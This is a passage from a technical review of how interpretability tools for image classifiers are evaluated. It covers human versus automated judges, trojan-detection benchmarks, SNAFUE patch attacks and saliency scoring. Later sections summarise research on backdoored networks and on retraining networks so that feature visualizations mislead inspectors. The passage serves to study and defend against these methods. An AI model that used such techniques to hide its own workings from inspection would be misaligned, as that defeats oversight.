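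| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Getting the same result on such different tasks is reassuring, but with six models, the correlations between the measures (0.80 to 0.84) are either barely significant or just short of significance.

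Free descriptions remove the distractors but add an automated judge after the human one. A person looks at the images and writes a description, such as "a dog's eye", which CLIP then scores. If CLIP fails to detect what the person saw, a correct description will get a low score. This risk is smaller here than in the trojan benchmark because CLIP compares the description with crops from real photographs, not with synthesized images. The scoring can still be coarse. In one example, CLIP apparently gave "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" the same score on whole photographs, and scored the more precise description higher only on the crops.

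CLIP was also one of the six models under test, so it was helping to score its own features. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions again with six other image-text models to check whether this affected the results. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP came last even when it did the scoring, but the CLIP features fell from third place to fifth when BLIP did.

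Across individual descriptions, the rank correlation between the new and original scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 in the paper's text, but from 0.70 to 0.91 in an appendix table. The method is therefore better suited to comparing whole models than to deciding whether a particular description is right. The researchers accept that an outside model introduces its own biases and cannot directly establish that a description fits the feature.

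Measuring agreement between people doesn't require CLIP, but people can agree on a wrong answer. The people who answered "bowl" to the fork question might have agreed very well in free descriptions and still been wrong. With implanted trojans, researchers can compare a description with the known trigger instead of using CLIP to check whether it fits the pictures.

### Confidence as a guide

Borowski and colleagues found that people were more confident with the type of image that led to more correct answers. In the study by Colin and colleagues, however, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although that model came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility.

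Feedback may explain the difference. In the two-photograph task, participants learned after each answer whether it was right, so they could adjust. People who wrote descriptions got no such feedback, and neither does an engineer who looks at a synthesized image of an unknown flaw.

Confidence ratings can still help distinguish between kinds of failure. If people disagree about a feature and are unsure, the images are probably ambiguous. If they are sure but describe the feature wrongly, the images may be actively misleading, which is worse because an engineer who feels certain has less reason to run another test. The trojan survey scores do not show whether the people who answered "bowl" were convinced or were choosing the least bad option.

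### What human answers cost

The usual argument for an automated judge is that people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automated measures, and an automated version of the two-photograph task followed.

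In *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues have since claimed to have cut the cost of a related task, in which people check written explanations of units, about 40-fold. Raters see an explanation such as "lizard" and mark which of 15 photographs contain one. The researchers then calculate how closely the presence of lizards matches the unit's activity across a whole image collection, not just in the images that activate it most.

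Choosing which photographs to show gives about a 13-fold saving. If 50 out of 50,000 photographs contain a lizard, a random sample of 180 will contain none about 84% of the time. The researchers therefore favour photographs that activate the unit unusually strongly or weakly and that SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, rates as likely to contain the concept. To avoid distorting the result, they weight each photograph by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and q is its actual chance, so a photograph made 100 times as likely to appear counts for a hundredth as much.

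A further saving of about three-fold comes from combining noisy answers more carefully. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the researchers found that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. That is a serious problem for rare concepts, because false sightings can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that a concept has a 5% chance of being in a photograph, and two raters say that it is there while a third says that it isn't. A majority vote would count it as present. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

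(0.87² × 0.13 × 0.05) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.05 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.95) ≈ 0.26

The researchers use this probability instead of a yes or no. They can also replace the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for the photograph, so the result combines human and automated judgement.

The size of the saving is uncertain. The 2025 version put the saving at 150-fold (30-fold from choosing photographs and five-fold from combining answers), but the published version gives a much smaller figure. For each explanation in the final study, three people rated 180 photographs at $0.004 per rating, or about $2.20 in total. Rating all 50,000 would have cost about $600. The cheaper estimate has an expected error of about 20% when SigLIP helps combine the answers and 25% when it doesn't.

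These methods weaken the cost argument for automation but don't remove it, partly because they rely on an automated judge. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), SigLIP alone is about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. SigLIP alone is therefore the better choice for researchers who can afford fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, and human ratings are better for those who can afford more than 1,000. At $0.004 each, 1,000 ratings cost $4 per explanation, so most research budgets can cover purely human judgement unless there are thousands of explanations to check.

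The benefit of choosing photographs also depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Where SigLIP was almost perfect, choosing photographs with its help reduced the error from 68% to 9%. Where it did little better than guess, the error was 27% either way. Automated help is therefore least useful for the concepts that most need a human judge. CLIP did so badly on most of the trojan questions that a similar model might not help much with them.

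The trojan surveys could not use the method as it stands, because each question was about ten particular images and there was no large collection to sample from. Another finding from Colin and colleagues is easier to apply. In a pilot study, they found that with a fixed budget, testing more units gives a more stable score for a model than testing each unit more thoroughly.

The same should hold for trojans, since the tools' scores vary so much from one trigger to the next. With ten people per question instead of 100, the standard error of a leading tool's average would grow by less than a tenth. Researchers could test ten times as many trojans with the same number of answers, although they would have to implant the extra trojans and generate images for them.

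The GoogLeNet estimate implies a cost of 12 or 13 cents per response, so the roughly 12,000 answers in the original trojan surveys would cost about $1,500. That is affordable for a single comparison of nine tools. But collecting people's answers would be too slow for a program that tries thousands of changes to a tool overnight, even if the answers were free.

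## Automated judges checked against human answers

To improve a tool automatically, a researcher needs a judge whose answers are close to those people would give. The fairest way to check this is to give the judge and a group of people the same task. Researchers have done this with several tasks other than finding trojans, and the results range from clear failure to almost the best agreement possible given the human data.

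### Recognising emotions in masked faces

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) compared three saliency methods on EmoPy, an open-source model that recognises emotions in faces. Saliency methods score each pixel of a picture by how much it matters to a model's output. The researchers showed 62 online participants only the highest-scoring pixels in photographs of angry and happy faces, starting with 5% of the picture and rising in ten steps to 60%. At each step, participants chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

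People were clearly most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layerwise relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. People could also choose "I don't know", an option the trojan surveys lacked. When few pixels were visible, almost twice as many people were willing to give an answer with guided backpropagation as with the gradient.

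The ranking is more convincing because the design probably reduced the differences between methods. Each participant saw the same ten photographs with all three methods, and anyone who had already seen 60% of a face could remember its expression when the photograph appeared again. The order was random, so this did not favour any method.

Biessmann and Refiano then gave the masked photographs to EmoPy and measured its accuracy, a common way of evaluating saliency methods without people. No method was clearly best, and the gradient, which had helped people least, sometimes ranked first.

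However, EmoPy was a very weak judge. Its reported precision and recall imply that it classified about 59% of 114 unmasked photographs correctly, while always answering "happiness" would have got 61%. The amounts of data were also unequal, because at each step people gave 620 answers per method and EmoPy gave only one per photograph. The study shows that a model's accuracy can be a useless substitute for people's accuracy, but a better model might have ranked the methods as people did.

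### Simulating the two-photograph task

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) built a program to replace participants in the two-photograph task. It measured how similar each of the two new photographs was to each of the nine references that strongly activate the unit, then chose the photograph that was most similar to any one reference.

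The program measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes two pictures through an image network and compares the network's responses at several layers. Klindt and colleagues tested how well the program predicted people's choices for units in a ResNet-50, using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The best value was 0.71, and the predictions were good only for ResNet-50's early layers. They called this a "good first proxy" and limited most of their later analysis to one early layer.

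Early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, while later ones respond more to whole objects. Two photographs of dogs can have very different colours and outlines, so a measure that works well for textures may miss what they have in common. Klindt and colleagues also simulated the task with a simpler measure, average colour, and a more abstract one, whether two pictures share a class label. In the main experiments, however, they used these measures to compare single neurons with combinations of neurons and did not check the measures against people's choices.

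The program also ignored the weakly activating references, which people seem to use to rule out a photograph. It will therefore sometimes disagree with people even if its measure of similarity is perfect.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

The next version, the Machine Interpretability Score, corrected both weaknesses. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the score, which estimates how often people would answer correctly for a given unit. The score uses both sets of references and a newer similarity measure, DreamSim. Like CLIP, DreamSim computes the cosine similarity between two pictures' vectors, but it combines several image networks, which its developers fine-tuned to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

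Let q₊ be the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and q₋ the one that activates it weakly. Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating references and E₋ the nine weakly activating ones. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the program calculates

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

Each difference measures how much better a photograph fits the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones. The right choice is clear if Δ₊ is much larger than Δ₋. The program converts the gap into a probability of answering correctly:

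p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A gap of zero gives p = 0.5, the same as guessing. The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one parameter, the constant α. They used the human results for a random 5% of the units and chose α so that the scores covered roughly the same range as people's. The paper gives α = 0.16, and the researchers probably divided by this value rather than multiplying by it. The gap between two differences of cosine similarities is at most 4, so multiplying by 0.16 would limit p to about 0.65, but the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some units. Dividing by 0.16 would allow such scores.

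Suppose that a unit responds to stripes. Its strongly activating references show striped objects and its weakly activating ones show landscapes. The two new photographs are a zebra, which activates the unit, and a beach, which does not. With invented similarities, a trial might look like this:

| | Similarity to striped objects | Similarity to landscapes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
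| Beach | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, and σ(1.875) is about 0.87. If ten of the 20 trials had this result and the other ten gave 0.60, the unit's score would be about 0.74.

The same 0.87 can come from elimination alone. If the zebra were equally similar to both sets, its difference would be zero, but a beach much closer to the landscapes, with a difference of −0.30, would still produce a gap of 0.30. The score therefore has the same weakness as the human task. Zimmermann and colleagues found that even an untrained network scored above chance and, judging by its images, its units seemed to depend heavily on colour.

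### How well it predicts people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with human results for 767 units in nine networks and found a correlation of 0.80 across units. Even a perfect prediction would not have reached 1, because each human score came from only about 30 people. If the true share of correct answers is 80%, for example, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this sampling error and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82.

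The researchers acknowledge that the existing data could therefore reveal almost no further improvement. The score may still be too inaccurate to replace an experiment on any particular unit. A correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in the human scores unexplained, and part of what looks like sampling error could be a real difference between units.

When the researchers averaged the scores for each network, the correlation with people rose to 0.98. That sounds like a much greater success, but it is an easier test. They repeated the analysis with LPIPS and with DISTS, another older measure of similarity:

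| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, individual units | Correlation with people, network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All three measures rank networks about equally well, although LPIPS is far worse at predicting individual units. A network's average covers many units, so errors that vary between units largely cancel out. Two of the networks also appear in several conditions, probably including the harder versions of the task, which would widen the spread of scores and make a high correlation easier to achieve.

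The strongest evidence comes from predictions made before anyone collected the human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from those that people had not yet been tested on in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then recruited 236 people to do the task. The units predicted to be easy averaged 0.99 in both networks, and those predicted to be hard averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. People did best on the easy units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the hard ones, and their results were close to the predicted values.

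The correlation in this experiment was 0.85, slightly higher than before. Choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so the increase is not evidence that the score had become more accurate. But the result does rule out that the score had merely been fitted to old data.

These tests used natural photographs as references. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried the score, with α and everything else unchanged, on feature visualizations, which are much closer to what a judge sees on the trojan benchmark. The correlation with human results was 0.95, but only for network averages. Even LPIPS does well on network averages with photographs, so this is weak evidence that the score could judge a particular set of synthetic images, as a comparison of tools requires.

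Where the score works, it saves a lot of money. The researchers used it on more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took less than an hour of computing per network on average. They estimate that a human experiment on that scale would cost more than a billion dollars. Their results suggest that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have units that are harder to understand (correlation of about −0.5).

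They also warn that people may start to optimise for such a score even though it does not fully match human judgement. This is a particular problem for the overnight search that makes an automated judge so attractive, because a program that keeps whichever changes raise the score will keep real improvements along with changes that exploit the score's mistakes. After thousands of changes, the score may no longer agree with people as well as it did when researchers first measured it, so they would need to test the final images on people.

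### Why this worked when CLIP did not

The Machine Interpretability Score's success doesn't contradict CLIP's failure on the trojan questions, because the two judges had quite different tasks. The score predicts how often people will be right, so if they are right 60% of the time on a confusing unit, a score of 0.60 is a perfect prediction. CLIP had to identify the trigger itself. CLIP's confidence is more comparable to the score, but its rank correlation with how easy people found each trigger was only 0.37.

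The unit task also requires much less recognition. The program has to match photographs with other photographs, and the researchers chose photographs from the extremes of the unit's responses. The program doesn't have to connect a distorted shape with the word "fork" or distinguish a donut from seven other baked goods.

DreamSim is better suited than CLIP to comparing pictures, because it was trained partly on human judgements of similarity, whereas CLIP learned to match pictures with text. This could matter for the patch and style trojans, where the options were pictures. The choice of measure can matter a lot. In the table for individual units, replacing LPIPS with DreamSim raised the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.80.

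The calibration also differed. Zimmermann and colleagues divided similarities by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25, while OpenAI's CLIP models multiply them by about 100. With two options, a similarity lead of 0.1 gives a probability of 65% with the smaller constant and more than 99.9% with the larger one. The similarities from the two models may have different spreads, so the constants are not directly comparable, but Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted theirs to human results, while CLIP's came from its original training. Better calibration could have made CLIP's confidence scores more sensible, but it would not have changed its wrong answers on the fork question.

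The subtraction is perhaps the most useful difference. If a zebra photograph is similar to almost everything, its similarities to both sets of references rise and Δ₊ stays the same. CLIP's scoring has no such correction, which may be why the word "sandwich" received suspiciously high scores for many tools.

Researchers could add a similar correction to the trojan questions by subtracting each option's similarity to an uninformative image, such as static. Suppose CLIP gives a visualization a similarity of 0.27 to "sandwich" and 0.26 to "fork", and so chooses "sandwich". If static has similarities of 0.27 and 0.23 to the same words, the corrected values are 0 for "sandwich" and 0.03 for "fork", and the choice changes to "fork". This might not be enough to make CLIP a good judge, but it would remove a preference unrelated to the tool's images.

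No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. An informative one would replace CLIP with DreamSim on the eight trojan questions that had pictures as options, and leave everything else unchanged. DreamSim does not accept text, so the natural-feature questions would need photographs of forks, apples and so on instead of words.

### Judges that see all the images together

A vision-language model judge can take several images and written instructions at once and answer in text. It therefore avoids one of CLIP's clearest disadvantages on the trojan questions, which was having to judge each of the ten images separately.

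Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* that a model describes a visual concept better when it sees more example images. They asked GPT-4.1 to describe what a set of strongly activating images had in common, then tested whether the description predicted which other images contained the concept. For synthetic faces, the score rose from 48% with one example to 61% with 24; random answers would score about 50%. The score also rose for microscope images of tissue and for satellite photographs.

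Combining the pictures into grids worked better for faces, while showing them separately worked better for tissue. GPT-4.1 both wrote and tested the descriptions, so descriptions could score higher because their wording suits GPT-4.1. To check the scoring, Meissen and colleagues used facial attributes with known labels. The correct labels scored 88% and the generated ones 85%, which suggests that the scoring was reasonable for simple attributes of clean images. This check did not compare the scoring with human raters.

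Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, made that comparison for images from 14 image generators. Three people and Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the images on four criteria. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, and did the same for Gemini. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Criterion | Person with other people | Gemini with people |
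|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Looks attractive | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Makes sense | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Free of visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 |

On the first three criteria, Gemini's answers matched people's answers slightly better than people's answers matched each other. This does not make Gemini a better judge than a person, because individual people's answers also reflect their tastes and lapses in attention. A model less affected by these can come closer to the average human answer even if it is worse at recognizing what the images show.

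For visual defects, such as unreadable text or extra limbs, Gemini agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. It was also too lenient, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that people are still needed for detailed criteria. This is a concern for trojans because the trace of a trigger may be a small detail in a strange picture. But rating defects is a different task from recognising an object such as a fork, so we can't infer from this result how well Gemini would answer the trojan questions.

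For images made from text alone, people and Gemini ranked the study's ten generators similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 computed from the published averages. The one large exception was UNO, which people ranked fifth, eight points ahead of Infinity, while Gemini ranked it eighth, one point behind Infinity. A researcher relying on Gemini to choose between those two would have picked the one people rated lower. Gemini did not generally favour its own family, since it rated images from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash lower than people did on four of the six tasks.

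### Position, criterion and guessing

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose questions look more like those in the trojan surveys. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues took figures from computer vision papers that compare the outputs of several methods, such as edited photographs or 3D shapes, and removed the methods' names. They then asked which output was best on a named criterion, with two to four options. The correct answer is the output claimed to be best in the source paper, and this output always came from that paper's own method or a variant of it.

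The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the authors on 68.6% of 309 questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. Two human raters answered some of the questions without knowing the authors' claims. When they gave an answer, they agreed with the authors 58% and 68% of the time. The benchmark's answers are therefore debatable, and a judge that scored 100% would agree with the authors far more often than independent readers do. On the 47 questions where both raters agreed with the authors, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a different answer about one time in five.

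The raters could also answer "cannot tell". One did so once in 126 questions and the other 38 times, so how often a rater abstains can depend heavily on the person.

Vu and colleagues also ran the kind of controls that the trojan experiment lacked. When given blank images or images from a different question, all six judges fell to roughly chance accuracy, so they were using the images. But the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when they were asked which output was better in general instead of being given a named criterion, so a judge asked about sharp edges may have been choosing the image that looked better overall.

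The judges' answers also changed with the order of the options. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same picture in every order on only 65% of the questions, and the smallest judge did so on 20%. CLIP cannot make this error, because its similarity to each option is the same wherever the option appears. A newer judge may therefore recognise images much better than CLIP and still make an error that CLIP does not.

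Training can reduce this error. Vu and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, on questions with the options in every cyclic order, and tested it on 538 questions from papers it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training without reordering the options raised accuracy by only two points, so most of the improvement seems to come from reordering. The trained judge still did no better with a named criterion than with the general question. These figures are not comparable with Gemini's 68.6%, which comes from a different set of questions.

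Using several models would not necessarily solve the problem. On ten of the 309 questions, none of the 21 judges agreed with the authors, and typically 17 of them chose the same alternative. A majority vote on such questions would only return that shared answer, which may or may not be right.

These studies suggest how to test a current vision-language model on the trojan questions. Researchers would show it all ten images together and ask each question with the options in several orders. They would also run two controls, one with static, which the survey lacked, and one with images made for a different trojan. They would count right answers, as the survey did, so that the model's scores could be compared with people's. The benchmark has been public since 2023, so they would also need to check that the model had not learned the answers from the published paper.

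### When a model could replace a rater

An automated judge can make some mistakes and still replace a human rater, since human raters make mistakes too. Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide when such a replacement is justified. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters. It allows the judge to do slightly worse than the rater because the judge is cheaper, and the judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters. *ImagenWorld* makes a similar comparison but reports correlations instead of a pass or a fail.

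This is a reasonable standard for labelling a large set of items, but it does not establish that the model will rank tools correctly. Suppose that nine tools each produce 100 sets of images, and that a typical person agrees with the others on 80% of them. A model agrees with people on 85% of the sets from eight of the tools but on only 40% from the ninth. Its overall agreement is

(8 × 85% + 40%) / 9 = 80%

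The model is as good as a typical person overall, yet it could rank the ninth tool last even if people would rank it first. To find such an error, researchers would have to compare the model with people separately for each tool. They would also have to repeat the check for any new kind of tool, because the old results would not cover its images.

Small differences between tools make the problem worse. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for describing features inside language models. In one test, a language model generated text with a feature amplified, and a judge, GPT-4o mini, had to pick which of three sets of text matched the feature's description. For one group of features in Gemma-2, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with descriptions from the usual method, and 56.5% and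 54.9% of the time with descriptions from two new methods.

The two new methods are only 1.6 points apart, so a very slight preference for the wording of one could reverse their order. Such a preference is possible, especially because GPT-4o mini also wrote these descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had people evaluate the descriptions of 100 features. With 100 yes-or-no judgements per method, the standard error of each score can be as high as five points, so the human evaluation could detect a very biased judge but could not settle a difference of 1.6 points.

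The test also rates a model by how well it agrees with people. A model that recognised the fork in the images where people answered "bowl" would count as a poor substitute for a human rater, even though it would be the better judge of what the images reveal about the classifier.

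## Testing the classifier directly instead of asking a viewer

People and automated judges don't run the classifier, so they can't tell whether it reacts to the fork they recognise or to something else in the same pixels. Even an automated judge that always agreed with people would have this limit.

To find out, a researcher can place the suspected feature in many ordinary pictures and count how often the classifier returns the target class. Some pictures may get that label anyway, so Casper and colleagues subtract them when they test SNAFUE's patches:

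success rate = (share labelled as the target class with the patch) − (share labelled as the target class without it)

If a classifier labels 30 of 50 bees "fly" with a patch and two without it, the success rate is 56%.

A plain grey square is also a useful control. SNAFUE's patches measure 100 by 100 pixels in pictures of 256 by 256, so each covers 15% of the picture and may hide the object in it. If a grey square of the same size changes the classifier's labels just as often, the patch's content is irrelevant.

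### Four possible outcomes

| Resembles the trigger? | Causes the error? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The smiley emoji itself, pasted into almost any photograph |
| Yes | No | The green star on a teapot, because that trojan works only on wallets |
| No | Yes | The incorrect triggers that Guo and colleagues found in a traffic-sign classifier |
| No | No | Presumably, a plain grey image from a failed run of an inner-neuron tool |

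The direct test measures only the effect on the classifier, whereas people and CLIP can judge only what a synthesized image resembles. The test can mislead if the researcher chooses the wrong pictures. For example, someone who pasted the green star on teapots would conclude that it was harmless.

Most of the tools optimise their synthesized images to affect the classifier, so testing those images is not enough. The researcher needs to test a new, ordinary picture of whatever the viewer named, such as the traffic light that made the classifier label a bee as a fly. A viewer's interpretation can fail this test. In the same project, the researchers also looked for natural patches that would make the classifier label traffic lights as flies, but the ones they identified did not work.

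Even the most obvious feature in an image may have little effect on a classifier's answer. When Casper and colleagues pasted photographs of the target class into other pictures, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. Yet a viewer asked why a classifier had answered "fly" would probably have pointed to the picture of a fly.

### What SNAFUE's screening can and cannot do

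SNAFUE includes a direct test of the classifier. It starts with about 265,000 natural images and discards those for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely labels. From the rest, it keeps the 300 whose representations in the classifier are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It pastes each of these into 50 pictures of the source class at random positions, then selects the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target class.

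*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* reports how well this works on a ResNet-18 without trojans. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers tried to make the network output the five labels it most often confused with that class. Of the 50,000 patches SNAFUE returned, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time. Of the control patches, which were cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% did.

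Unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object, such as a fire engine. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The classifier may have been responding to patterns in the synthetic patches that no photograph in the collection contained. A viewer could have correctly named an object in one of those patches and still been wrong about what caused the misclassification.

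The success rates of the natural patches may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same 50 pictures to select the patches and to score them. If 300 patches each had a true success rate of 10%, the highest-scoring one would typically reach about 24% on 50 pictures by chance. Testing the final ten patches on new pictures would remove this bias.

SNAFUE can miss a trigger even though it screens candidates for their effect on the classifier. It missed two of the four patch triggers that Casper and colleagues had added to its collection. These triggers work on 92% to 98% of pictures, so they probably never reached the final round, rather than being eliminated in it.

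SNAFUE's filter could have removed the missing triggers. A network trained to label any image containing a smiley as "bullfrog" may well give that label to the smiley alone, and SNAFUE would then discard it for looking like the target class. If this is the reason, the missing triggers should be the smiley and the clownfish, which work on any picture. Alternatively, the classifier may not have represented the missing triggers and the synthetic patches similarly enough.

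An effective patch can also be uninformative. In one search, SNAFUE made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in pictures of African elephants. The test correctly detects an effect, but someone still has to judge that confusing two kinds of elephant reveals little about the network.

In the search for patches that make the classifier label one breed of dog (a redbone) as another (a vizsla), the pictures had too many features in common: brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. More viewers could not have determined which of these affected the classification. The researchers could instead have tested patches with every combination of the five features, including brown fur without eyes and grass without an animal. With 50 pictures for each of the 32 combinations, that makes 1,600 classifications, which a computer can run quickly. Testing the features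 only one at a time could miss an effect that occurs only when two are combined.

### Scoring saliency maps without a viewer

If researchers know where a trigger is, they can also score some tools without a viewer. Casper and colleagues did this for 16 saliency methods (by their count, although they name only 15). They pasted the patch triggers into 100 pictures and gave these to each method, which is far more help than the feature synthesis tools had. They then calculated the correlation between each method's map and a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

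The baseline for the saliency methods was a simple edge detector. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains, following earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, that an edge detector's maps can look coherent even though they are unrelated to the model's decision. If a saliency method scores no higher than the edge detector, its score is therefore no evidence that it reveals anything about the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on the two networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of a picture at a time and measures how the output changes, so it tests the classifier directly.

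In a later revision of *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) read these results more favourably, saying that most of the methods approximately located the trigger even though they failed to beat the baseline. Both descriptions can be true, since a patch often has more edges than the picture around it.

An accurate map can also get a low score. The patches cover about 8% of the picture. If the classifier recognises the smiley only by its eyes and mouth, and these fill a quarter of the patch, a map that marks exactly those pixels has a correlation of only 0.48 with the mask, while a map that marks the whole patch gets 1.

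This method cannot score style trojans. Repainting changes the whole picture, so the mask would be 1 everywhere, and the correlation with a constant is undefined. A synthesized image of elephant skin also has no known patch location to compare with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the insertion test, which doesn't need a mask. The test starts with a blurred picture, restores the pixels in the saliency map's order of importance, and records the classifier's output. If the map is right, the classifier's confidence should rise quickly. Because it needs no mask, the test could also check saliency maps when nobody implanted the flaw.

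Scores for feature visualizations need more care. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes three that need no viewer. Two measure how closely the images resemble natural pictures of their class, and the third measures how consistent they are with other classifiers. A visualization that revealed a trojan would probably score poorly on all three. For example, an image for "cicada" that showed a fork would not resemble cicadas, and a network without the trojan would not label it "cicada".

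### Visualizations that are unrelated to a network's behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations can be completely misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualization. A unit with this circuit might respond to feathers in photographs, but during visualization the circuit switches to another signal and the resulting image shows a donut. They changed the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

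A viewer who correctly identified the donut in the image would still be wrong about what the unit responds to. Pasting real donuts into photographs would reveal the mistake, because the circuit barely changes the unit's response to photographs.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that anyone who inspects the network's structure can easily spot these circuits. Their own method does not change the structure. It retrains the network so that optimisation from the usual starting points moves towards an image the attacker chose. This worked on convolutional networks and vision transformers, although on a ResNet-50 the result kept only parts of the chosen image, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern. They also propose a simple defence that recovers what the feature actually responds to. *From Feature Visualization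 to Visual Circuits* (2024) also uses retraining and penalises changes to the network's outputs, while Bareeva and colleagues penalise changes to its internal activations as well.

Most developers are not trying to deceive anyone, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmanipulated Inception-V1. They compared how its layers respond to a class's visualization and to photographs of the same class. They used a similarity scale on which two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

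They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. For a trojaned class, however, a low score could be a good sign. If an image for "cicada" shows a fork, the network should not process it like a cicada, and photographs of forks would be a better comparison.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images that activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee a correct prediction of its response to other images. For any prediction method, there are two networks with the same extreme images that respond so differently to other images that, for at least one network, the method does no better than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's range.

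The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that feature visualizations usually mislead. Most viewers of the target CPPN identified the fork. Geirhos and colleagues consider visualizations useful and recommend them for exploring a network rather than for confirming a conclusion about it.

### Telling a flawed network from a normal one

Denain and Steinhardt asked whether visualizations change when a network's behaviour does. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. Some of these had backdoors (another name for trojans), and others had never seen a particular class or had learned from pictures with blurred faces. The researchers tested four saliency methods and Caricatures, a kind of feature visualization that shows how a layer represents a given picture. For each picture, they calculated

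anomaly score = (average distance from the normal networks' visualizations) / (average distance between the normal networks' visualizations)

A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 pictures was higher than that of every normal network. All five methods detected most of the networks whose overall accuracy had clearly dropped. None detected the network trained on blurred faces or the three networks with a missing class. An ordinary test set would have revealed a missing class, because accuracy on that class fell to zero.

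Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance with LPIPS, as Klindt and colleagues had, and repeated the analysis using two other image networks within LPIPS. The table shows how many of the six backdoored networks each method detected.

| Method | LPIPS with AlexNet | LPIPS with VGG | LPIPS with SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 |
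| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 5 | 6 |

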